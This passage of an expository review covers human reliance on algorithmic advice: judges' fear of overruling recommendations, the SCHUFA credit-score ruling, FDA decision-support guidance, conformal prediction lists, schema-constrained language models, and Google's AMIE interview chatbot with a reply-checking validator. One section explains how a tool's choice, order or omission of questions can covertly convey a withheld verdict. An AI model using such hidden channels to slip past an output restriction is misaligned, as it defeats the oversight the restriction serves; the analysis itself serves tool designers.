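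### What a recommendation makes people afraid of

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models that fear mathematically. It begins with a judge who may release a defendant or jail them before trial. Suppose that releasing someone who then commits a crime is three times as bad as jailing someone who would not have committed one. By the threshold formula, the judge should release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

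Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and a crime follows, newspapers will report that the judge ignored the warning. McLaughlin and Spiess represent this as an extra penalty, which the judge bears only after going against the recommendation and being wrong. If the extra penalty is 6 on the same scale, the judge's threshold for jail falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 6), or 10%, and the judge jails a defendant with a 20% risk who should be released. A recommendation to release has the opposite effect. If wrongly jailing someone against it carries an extra penalty of 1, the threshold rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 40%, and the judge releases some people who should stay in custody.

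The judge in this model understands the algorithm perfectly and does not overtrust it, but may still follow it even after seeing something in court that the algorithm could not know. Training people about automation bias would therefore not help, since they defer to protect themselves, not because they reason badly. The surgical resident who told Mastrianni and colleagues about being afraid to go against the AI described much the same pressure.

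Replacing the recommendation with a probability removes the pressure only if nobody treats the number as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess think people often will, as when a doctor takes a high risk score to mean "order the test". A lawyer can also quote "the computer gave a 70% risk" as easily as "the computer said to treat". They suggest that a tool should sometimes give a "don't know" or no score in borderline cases where it has little to add. The judge then has no recommendation to defy and goes back to the 25% threshold. Little is lost, because the score would have been uninformative. Where the tool still gives recommendations, it should less often give the one that people are most afraid to overrule.

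*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sets out a way to choose recommendations according to how people respond to them, compared with what they would have done without one. This is a theory, and its numbers depend on costs that nobody has measured. However, the paper cites Albright (2023), who found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

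Their argument is partly compatible with the fact-checking results. Under both, a tool could give its answer when it is confident, and a middling probability has little value. They differ on how people respond to a confident tool. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, so disclosure helped, while a judge who is afraid to overrule it would give it too much. Which problem is worse in a given hospital or court depends largely on what happens to people who overrule the tool and turn out to be wrong. A hospital could reduce the fear by reviewing bad outcomes the same way whether or not the doctor followed the tool. That might help more than redesigning the screen, and it would let the hospital keep showing the probabilities that help.

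### When a credit score counts as the decision

European courts have had to decide whether a probability can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

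The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person consents, but people then have safeguards such as the right to contest the decision before a human. If SCHUFA's argument was correct, the score fell outside this rule because a lender made the decision to refuse.

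On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because an applicant might not get an explanation from either the agency or the lender. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but said it had decided nothing, and the lender made the decision but could not explain the score.

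The ruling concerns people's rights over their data, and the court did not consider whether loan officers decide well. But its reasoning matches the threshold formula, because a probability becomes a decision when someone acts on it almost automatically. Removing the word "refuse" from the output changes nothing if the lender still refuses every applicant below the cut-off. To show that its own staff make the decisions, a lender would probably need records of the low-scoring applicants they accepted and their reasons for accepting them.

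## Lists in place of a single answer

US regulators, like the European court in the SCHUFA case, have treated a risk score as more than information. In 2022 they took the position that software giving a doctor a score or a single answer was a medical device, while software listing several options might not be. One reason they gave was that people are more likely to accept an answer uncritically when it is the only one offered. This claim is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it. Their experiments suggest that people choose better from short lists than from long ones, and that a list helps most when it has been narrowed to one option.

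### One answer or several under US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a manufacturer to get clearance or approval before selling a medical device, and software can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

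1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The third criterion does not specify how many options a recommendation must contain. FDA (2022) decided in its earlier guidance that software failed this criterion if it gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of options passed, even one in order of priority. A program that listed approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer could therefore avoid regulation, while one that used the same diagnosis and biopsy result to pick a single drug could not.

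FDA also counted a probability or risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so "asthma 80%" failed, while a list such as "asthma, bronchitis, heart failure" could pass. The agency treated a probability as more like a single answer than a list is. That makes sense when the probability is far from the treatment threshold, but not when it is near it.

FDA gave automation bias as its reason. It wrote that a user given one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The only source it cited for this was a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support.

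Because the FDA accepted ranked lists, developers could satisfy the rule without withholding anything. A program could list its preferred answer first and two weaker candidates below it, and a busy doctor could still accept the first one.

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, the law firm Sidley's response to the 2022 guidance, objects that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one option is by far the most probable. The break-even ratio supports this. If the first name is right in 97% of cases, the ratio is about 32, so extra names that lower doctors' accuracy by one point in those cases would have to raise it by about 32 points in the rest to break even. An unlikely diagnosis on the screen may also prompt needless tests. Sidley adds that FDA said in a webinar that advice to "do nothing" counts as a specific recommendation, so a program that advised leaving a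 patient alone could fail the criterion.

### The revision of January 2026

FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements.

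FDA also deleted the sentence about risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, that the agency did not accept that such scores can meet the criterion. It only gave examples of scores for which it would use its discretion not to enforce its requirements. They find it unclear why FDA did not change its interpretation instead, since the result for developers is the same, although discretion is easier to withdraw.

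The guidance pairs software that FDA would leave alone with similar software that it would still oversee.

| FDA would not enforce device requirements | FDA would still oversee the software |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such a problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
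| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Suggests several diagnoses, or one when the alternatives are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or signals |

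FDA gives ten counterexamples like those in the right-hand column. Only the definitive diagnosis program gives a more conclusive output, and it also analyses images or signals. The other nine depend on what data the software uses or how urgent the decision is. For instance, both antibiotic programs name a single drug. The form of the output therefore matters much less than it did in 2022.

The exception for single answers still requires someone to determine that no other option is appropriate. In the diagnosis example, the software would presumably do this itself, showing one name when it rates the others highly improbable. FDA gives no figure for "highly improbable". An overconfident model would drop the alternatives in cases where it was wrong and a doctor needed to see them.

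FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth and removed the claim that single answers make the bias more likely. It now considers whether professionals have enough time and information to review the basis for a recommendation, and a list does not guarantee either. In one of FDA's examples, a program that ranks treatments for depression using results from clinical studies remains a device because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

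It makes more sense to consider whether a doctor can check a tool's answer than to count how many answers it gives. But disclosure alone may achieve little, since people in the apartment and chest X-ray experiments often missed a model's errors even when they could see how it worked. FDA seems aware of part of the problem, as it now advises developers to avoid overloading users and to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

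Software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth criterion, because FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that raises an alarm when a patient's records show signs of sepsis is a device, and it would remain one if it listed three possible causes instead but clinicians were meant to act on the list at once. Sidley had argued that urgent situations sometimes call for more automation. That may well be true, as it is for collision warnings, but device regulation still allows urgent software and lets FDA ask for evidence beforehand.

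The revision has also drawn the opposite criticism. FDA's commissioner presented the changes as cutting "unnecessary regulation", and the agency made them without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also point out that FDA says predicting an event within 24 hours is too soon to avoid review, but doesn't say how far ahead a prediction must be.

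Neither criticism supports judging a model's safety by how many answers it gives. A bad model can give three wrong answers as easily as one, and naming only one drug does not make a well-tested model dangerous.

### Generative tools that direct without giving a verdict

Counting answers is even less useful for a chatbot, which can steer someone towards a decision over several messages without ever stating one. The FDA took up this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging a function's risk by what the function does and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving non-directive information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

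*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive, while urging someone to seek emergency care is directive. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries much more, although the software only supplies information in both cases.

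FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and would judge it on substance. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. This fits the flight-simulator result, in which adding "Verify" to a command did not reduce errors. By the same reasoning, adding two implausible diagnoses to a list should not make it much less directive, although FDA does not give that example.

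Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA's concern that a tool might begin a conversation with general information and drift towards telling the user what to do. Over successive messages, a patient might ask what causes chest pain, mention being young, and mention having exercised that morning. Three harmless answers could leave the patient convinced that a strained muscle is to blame. Innolitics reports that FDA would therefore assess tools on realistic conversations. FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure, since a tool that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm too.

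FDA is considering whether patients need more protection than professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It raises a similar question about generalists who use tools in a specialist's field. Considering the user's expertise usefully adds to the simple ranking of outputs, because a list of four rare diseases may help a specialist choose but only worry a patient.

The paper does not change policy, and FDA stopped taking comments on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Covington also notes that the framework does not settle whether a particular function is a device, which is the first thing most developers will want to know.

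### How a tool can decide what to list

A list fixed at three answers is too long for an easy case and may be too short for a hard one. Conformal prediction adjusts the length to the case. It produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, which a developer can add to an existing model without retraining it.

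Suppose a hospital wants lists that omit the true diagnosis at most 10% of the time. It would proceed as follows:

1. Collect past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. Score each case by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 0.60, the score is 0.40. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
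3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than that. If the 90th score is 0.85, this means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

The method works because, if the new patient resembles the 99 earlier ones, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions when ranked with their scores. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th-lowest earlier score, so the list contains the true diagnosis. This does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model can also reach 90%, but it needs longer lists.

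Suppose the model gives the 71-year-old woman with fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure a 0.70 probability of sepsis, 0.17 of a clot in the lung, 0.08 of heart failure and 0.05 of everything else combined. Only sepsis and the clot reach 0.15, so the doctor would see a list of those two. If a further test raised sepsis to 0.90, the list would contain only sepsis. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over ten diagnoses, none would reach 0.15 and the list would be empty.

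If the woman actually has heart failure, her list of two omits it, and she is among the 10% of patients whose diagnosis the hospital accepted the lists would miss. The hospital could aim for 95% coverage instead by taking the 95th score. If that score were 0.93, the cut-off would fall to 0.07 and her list would include heart failure, but many other patients' lists would also grow.

The 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists can fail much more often for some groups. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients have familiar symptoms, and their lists contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time. The other 100 have unusual symptoms, and their lists contain it only 45% of the time. The lists then include the correct diagnosis for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, or 90%, but omit it for 55 of the 100 with unusual symptoms. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the promised rate may not hold within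 subgroups, including cases with long lists.

The promise also fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones, as they might in another hospital or during an epidemic. A disease the model never learned cannot appear on any list. Even if new patients are like the earlier ones, the long-run rate for a particular set of 99 past cases would typically differ from 90% by about three points, because the set is so small.

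### Choosing from a list

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit from these lists. They recruited 450 people online for three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both would contain the true answer about equally often. They told participants how often that was, but not which answer the model ranked most likely.

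| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Model's first choice was right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Top three contained the true answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal list contained the true answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than people who saw three answers and people who had no help. On emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw three answers. People who saw three answers were significantly more accurate than people who had no help on emotions and names, but not on objects. Neither kind of list consistently saved time.

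Conformal lists are shorter on average than fixed ones, and their length indicates the model's uncertainty. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. Participants also learned the correct answer after every choice, so they could find out how far to trust a short list. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

The advantage was greatest where the conformal list contained only one answer. In those cases the model was confident, and people were more accurate when they saw its one answer than when they saw the same model's top three, which added two unlikely answers. This comes close to testing Sidley's argument directly, and the result supports it. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test its significance, but they saw the same trend on all three tasks.

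The results also show a drawback of hiding the model's first choice. On emotions, someone who copied that choice would have been right 67.2% of the time, eight points more often than people who chose from the conformal lists. The true answer was missing from only 8.2% of those lists, yet people were wrong 40.9% of the time, so at least four in five of their mistakes came when the right answer was on the list.

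That comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because emotions in online comments are ambiguous and the model had probably learned the annotators' habits by training on labels from the same collection. But the model alone also beat every group of people on names, where there is less room for opinion. People did better than the model only on objects, where even those without help beat it.

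People became less accurate as the lists grew longer, though people with no help also struggled with the cases that had long lists. Doctors need the most guidance in these difficult cases, where a list should be most useful, but a long list gives them less guidance than a short one. They can still take its length as a warning to slow down or call a colleague.

People evidently still adopted the model's mistakes when it offered them several answers. The model was poor at recognising some objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with conformal lists tended to do worse on these than people with no help.

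Better models also produce more lists that contain only one answer. In a further test with 100 new participants, the researchers used a weaker model for the object task. Its first choice was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the stronger model. Conformal lists were much more helpful with the stronger model, largely because more of them contained a single answer. So if a developer adopts conformal lists to withhold verdicts, the tool will give more verdicts as it improves. That may be acceptable, because a restriction is hardest to justify when the tool is nearly always right.

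### When the right answer is not on the list

Participants in that experiment could choose an answer that was not on their list. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed forbidding this. If people must choose from the list, they no longer have to judge when to trust the model, and the designer controls how often the list omits the true answer. The drawback is that people are certain to be wrong when it does.

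According to Cresswell and colleagues, the 2022 proposal relied on simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then tested it on people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), in which 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about 1,200 images. Each image belonged to one of 16 categories, such as animals or vehicles. In one version, people could choose only from the list, while in the other they could also select "Other" and name a different category.

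People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, across all list settings that performed reasonably well. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's first choice was right 84.8% of the time.

For the forced choice to win, people who were free to leave the list must have lost more by leaving good lists than they gained by leaving bad ones. Let c be the share of lists that contain the true answer. Suppose that people who are free to leave recover the true answer in r per cent of the cases where the list omits it, and that forcing them to stay raises their accuracy by d points on the other lists. Forcing them is better if

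c × d > (1 − c) × r.

Suppose the list contains the truth 90% of the time, and people free to answer outside it would find the truth in 40% of the remaining cases. Restricting them to the list then improves overall accuracy if d, the gain when the list contains the truth, exceeds about 4.4 points. The required gain is small because the list rarely omits the truth.

The result is thus evidence of underreliance. People given a good list strayed from it too often, and the remedy was to make them rely on it more. The result does not support the idea that a list protects people from a model's mistakes.

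Other evidence suggests that people seldom find the right answer when a list omits it. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, the model's top three answers omitted the true one about 5% of the time, but people chose an answer outside the list only about 3% of the time. Even if all those choices had been correct, people would have recovered only about three in five of the missing answers. With conformal lists, people chose an answer outside the list about as often as the list omitted the true one, but these may not have been the same cases.

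A forced choice is much harder to defend in a hospital than in a picture quiz. With 90% lists, doctors would have to record a wrong diagnosis for one patient in ten, including some for whom they had decisive evidence of the right one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to aircraft controls that stop pilots from taking certain actions. Those controls usually block plainly dangerous actions, but a conformal list can rule out a diagnosis only because a model estimated its probability at 14%. Letting doctors leave the list if they record their reason would be a reasonable compromise, but neither version of the experiment tested it.

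Even where a forced choice is acceptable, someone has to decide how often the list may omit the truth. Short lists are easier to choose from but leave out the right answer more often, so the best setting depends on the people as well as the model. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a way to find it by observing users. Their 120 calibration images allowed 120 possible settings. The software tries the middle one on a person and uses the result to infer what would have happened with others:

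- If the person chooses correctly, the software assumes that he or she would also have succeeded with any shorter list that still contained the true answer.
- If the person chooses wrongly although the true answer was listed, it assumes that a longer list would not have helped.
- If the true answer was missing, any shorter list would have failed too.

Each result gives information about at least half of the settings still in question, so about seven trials are enough to learn something about all 120. The software repeats the process and discards settings that are clearly worse. Nobody can directly verify what a person would have done with a different list. However, people did choose better from shorter lists unless the images were very easy, which is consistent with the assumptions. The method also needs the true answer after each choice. A hospital could meet that condition with old cases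 whose outcomes it already knows, but not by experimenting on patients in the emergency department.

### Lists compared with single answers

Neither of these human experiments included a group that saw only the model's first choice, so they cannot show whether a list reduces overreliance compared with a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues describe one earlier study that made this comparison, by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022). But its researchers hand-picked the images to highlight cases in which the single answer was wrong or the lists were short. This selection favours lists, just as a high error rate favours any restriction.

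The closest test of lists with doctors is Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment. Physicians given two or three options did somewhat worse than those given one recommendation, though the difference may have been due to chance. The options weren't designed to include the best treatment at a known rate, but the single recommendation was usually not optimal, so a list could often have improved on it.

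A list can improve on a single answer only when the model's first choice is wrong but the right answer appears further down. Cresswell and colleagues' figures show how often this usually happens. The share of such cases is roughly the percentage of lists that contain the right answer minus the percentage of first choices that are right.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice right: a list may distract | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
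| First choice wrong, truth on the list: a list may rescue | 10.8% | 24.6% | 7.1% |
| Truth not on the list | 5.9% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| Points to gain in rescue cases per point lost to distraction | 7.7 | 2.7 | 12.8 |

The last row is a version of the break-even ratio that assumes people do equally well with a list and with a single answer when the truth is on neither. On emotions, a list is worth showing if, for each point it loses when the model's first choice is right, it gains 2.7 points when the first choice is wrong but the truth is on the list. On names, it has to gain almost 13. Lists therefore suit tasks where the model's first choice is often wrong but its second or third is right, which may be true of many early diagnoses.

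Conformal lists are more likely than fixed-length lists to meet these ratios, because they shrink to one name in many of the cases where extra names could only distract. Under the 2022 guidance, a one-name list would have counted as a specific output, which gave developers who wanted to stay exempt a reason to add names. FDA's 2026 example of software that suggests several diagnoses, or one when the others are highly improbable, is compatible with a list whose length varies with the evidence.

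## Language-model tools built to withhold the verdict

Many of the tools described so far score a fixed set of answers, so they can't return anything their designers did not list. A language model can write anything, so a designer who wants findings and questions but no diagnosis has to stop it from adding one. Software can reliably remove the diagnosis field, but it has far less control over whether the text in the remaining fields reveals a diagnosis. In three medical systems that developers have trialled or brought to market, someone still receives a full recommendation, because the restriction is on what the patient is told, when the advice is given or what the language model itself can output.

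### Three ways to enforce a schema

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one.

The easiest way to impose a schema is to describe it in the prompt. Models usually comply, but nothing prevents one from adding "This looks like sepsis" at the end. A validator is a program that checks the finished output and rejects it, or has the model try again, if it breaks the schema. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is still writing. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick explain in *The Format Tax* (2026), the software blocks every token that would break the schema at that point. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 100%:

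New probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the next token must name a field, and the model assigns probabilities of 60% to "diagnosis", 30% to "findings" and 10% to "questions". If the schema has no diagnosis field, the software blocks that token, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The model cannot write a diagnosis field, however high a probability it assigns to one.

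A schema for a sepsis tool might have three fields. The last column shows a possible output for the 71-year-old woman with a fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure.

| Field | What the schema allows | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Up to six measurements, each with a value, unit and time | Blood pressure 96/58 mmHg, 09:10; lactate 3.1 mmol/L, 09:25 |
| Missing data | Any items from a fixed list of tests | Blood culture, urine output |
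| Questions | Exactly three from a fixed list of 20 | Where could an infection have started? Is either leg swollen? Has she had a recent operation? |

The schema forbids any other field, but it does not ensure that the contents are correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can return a "wrong answer, valid schema". If a model miscopied a lactate of 3.1 from the record as 1.3, the output would still satisfy every rule in the table. A validator could catch that mistake by comparing each value with the record.

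### What a format costs in accuracy

A schema would be a poor safeguard if it made the model less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, requesting answers either in free text or in one of four formats. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, merely requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In a direct comparison, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding, which forces the output to follow the format, lowered it by a further 1.6.

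Three of the four commercial models performed no worse on average when the prompt requested a format. One of the three did much worse when constrained decoding enforced the format, except when the format was JSON, which is commonly used to pass data between programs.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reached a more favourable conclusion about blocking tokens. When they kept the prompt and the required format the same, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several names, it raised one model's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4% when the reasoning before the answer was identical. The two studies may disagree partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if the software cannot extract it, so anything that keeps the output easy to extract improves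 the score. Lee and colleagues look for the answer by other means when the format fails.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a given line of reasoning, blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely as long as the schema permits that answer. A tool with closed lists can fail to meet this condition. If the 20 questions do not include the one this patient needs, the tool cannot produce the best output.

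Other results are just as mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study that found strict enforcement lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and another that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The tests described here used puzzles and exam-style problems, so they don't show whether a schema would make a model choose worse questions about a patient. For a strong current model, the loss in performance is probably small.

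Designers can recover most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before it fills in the fields. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do both in one pass that adds only 5 to 20 tokens. However, a model that reasons freely about a patient will probably settle on a diagnosis first and choose its findings and questions afterwards. The diagnosis would then influence everything on the screen, even though the tool withholds it.

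### How much an output without a verdict can reveal

The sepsis tool picks three questions in order from 20, so it can produce 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different sequences. The choice of sequence can carry up to log₂(6,840) ≈ 12.7 bits of information, while one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a patient has sepsis. In principle, the tool could use its questions as a code for thousands of different diagnoses.

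Even with a tighter schema, the tool's choice of questions can still convey a verdict. If it always lists its questions in alphabetical order, 1,140 combinations remain, or about 10.2 bits of information. Even a choice between two questions can convey a yes or a no. To rule this out, the tool would have to ask every patient the same questions.

These figures are upper limits. How much a tool reveals depends on how closely its output follows the hidden verdict. A tool that chose its questions at random would reveal nothing, however many it had to choose from. Suppose the hidden verdict is suspected sepsis for half of the patients, and the tool asks where an infection could have started in 90% of those cases and 20% of the others. A doctor who guessed the verdict from that question alone would be right 85% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

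The verdict can get out through at least four channels.

| Channel | How it could reveal a suspicion of sepsis | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The tool asks where an infection could have started | Ask every patient the same questions |
| Order | Lactate comes first among the findings | Use a fixed order |
| Omission | The findings leave out a swollen leg, which would suggest a clot | Show every abnormal finding |
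| Free text | A question asks how soon antibiotics can start | Allow only questions written in advance |

Each remedy makes the tool less useful. Fixed questions will often be irrelevant, and a complete list of abnormal findings may be too long to read. Free text is the hardest channel to control because constrained decoding checks which tokens are allowed, not what a sentence implies, so a leading question can still satisfy the schema.

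A tool that offers several options can still express a preference by the order in which it lists them. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists several treatments, the conditions under which each makes sense, and the unanswered questions that could change the plan. For one patient, a 68-year-old on continuous oxygen whose cancer might have returned, the system kept three options open but ranked conservative radiotherapy first.

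In their experiment, 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment strategies for such cases. The researchers scored each strategy from 0 to 100 on how fully it met requirements set by a panel of specialists. Adjusted scores averaged 53.4 for physicians working unaided, 61.1 with reference material and 66.3 with the tool. A physician could raise this score by copying the tool's conditions into the answer, so the gain does not show that anyone reasoned better or would have noticed a bad suggestion.

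### Testing whether a reader can recover the verdict

A designer can measure how much a restricted output reveals by asking people to guess the verdict behind it. The designer runs the model on past cases and saves both the restricted output and the verdict the model would have given. One group of doctors then reads only the patient's record, while another also reads the restricted output. Both groups guess the model's verdict.

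The test needs a group that sees only the record, because doctors can often suspect sepsis from a raised lactate and low blood pressure without any hint from the tool. A correct guess therefore does not by itself prove that the output revealed anything about the verdict. If doctors guess the tool's verdict 70% of the time from the record and 85% of the time with the output as well, the output accounts for the extra 15 points.

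The most informative cases are those in which the hidden verdict was wrong. Suppose the tool's hidden verdict is sepsis for a group of patients who actually have a clot in the lung. If 30% of doctors who read only the record guess sepsis, and 60% of those who also see the tool's questions do, the questions are leading doctors to the tool's mistake. Tian and colleagues' evidence display would probably have done badly on this test, since people who saw it switched to the model's hidden answer almost as often as people who saw the prediction itself.

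A second language model could take the doctors' place and check thousands of cases cheaply. But it might detect patterns that no doctor would notice, so it could infer the tool's opinion from output that doesn't reveal it to doctors in practice. The designer should also ask the doctors for their own diagnoses, because they might recognise the tool's opinion and still reject it.

### An interview without a diagnosis

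Google's AMIE is a medical chatbot that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that takes a patient's history but is not allowed to diagnose the patient or give them individual advice. A physician reviews the case afterwards and decides what to tell the patient.

The researchers did not trust a prompt alone to enforce this rule, because a worried patient may press for an answer and a model trained to be helpful may give one. They added a validator, a second AI agent that checks each reply before the patient sees it and revises it up to three times if it contains individual advice. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

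The supervising physician sees the full transcript in one panel and a note in another, with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnosis with alternatives, and a plan. A third panel contains a draft message that tells the patient the diagnosis and next steps. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation instead. Constrained decoding enforces the note's layout, so in this system the note always has a section for the likely diagnosis.

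AMIE mostly complied with the restriction on giving individual advice. Across 60 scripted cases, reviewers judged that it avoided such advice in 90% of interviews, compared with 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for early-career physicians working under the same rule. None of AMIE's lapses was clear-cut. However, the rule is hard to apply. When three raters examined earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80% of the chatbot's messages.

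The physicians accepted AMIE's draft message, often after editing it, in 56 of the 60 cases. Their edits improved the diagnosis in about four cases and made it worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues suggest this could partly be regression towards the mean, since AMIE's diagnoses were good to begin with. They also note that the physicians had no training in the task.

The study did not measure overreliance directly. It included no deliberately wrong diagnoses, and no group of physicians worked from the transcript without AMIE's conclusions. AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 of the 60 cases, and edits improved only about four diagnoses altogether, so physicians probably left most of those errors in place. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different rating methods. The right diagnosis was also among the listed alternatives in roughly half of the 11 cases.

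Supervision also depends on how much of the case the physician reads. In one note, AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician would have had to read the transcript to catch the mistake. Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, and a physician in a hurry could save more time by skipping the transcript. Physicians often shortened the notes by deleting AMIE's reasons for its diagnosis, which left the next reader with less to check the diagnosis against.

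Patients may learn more than the rule is meant to allow. During the interview, AMIE draws up a list of possible diagnoses and chooses questions to distinguish between them. A patient asked about weight loss and coughing up blood may well guess which diagnoses are being considered.

A patient waiting for the physician's message can describe the same symptoms to an unrestricted chatbot. The patients in this study were actors with no illness to worry about, so the study could not show how many real patients would do this. If many did, withholding the diagnosis would mainly change where they got it, and no physician would be checking the other chatbot's answers. A doctor whose hospital tool returns only questions could also use an unrestricted chatbot on a phone.

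### A traffic light with advice behind it

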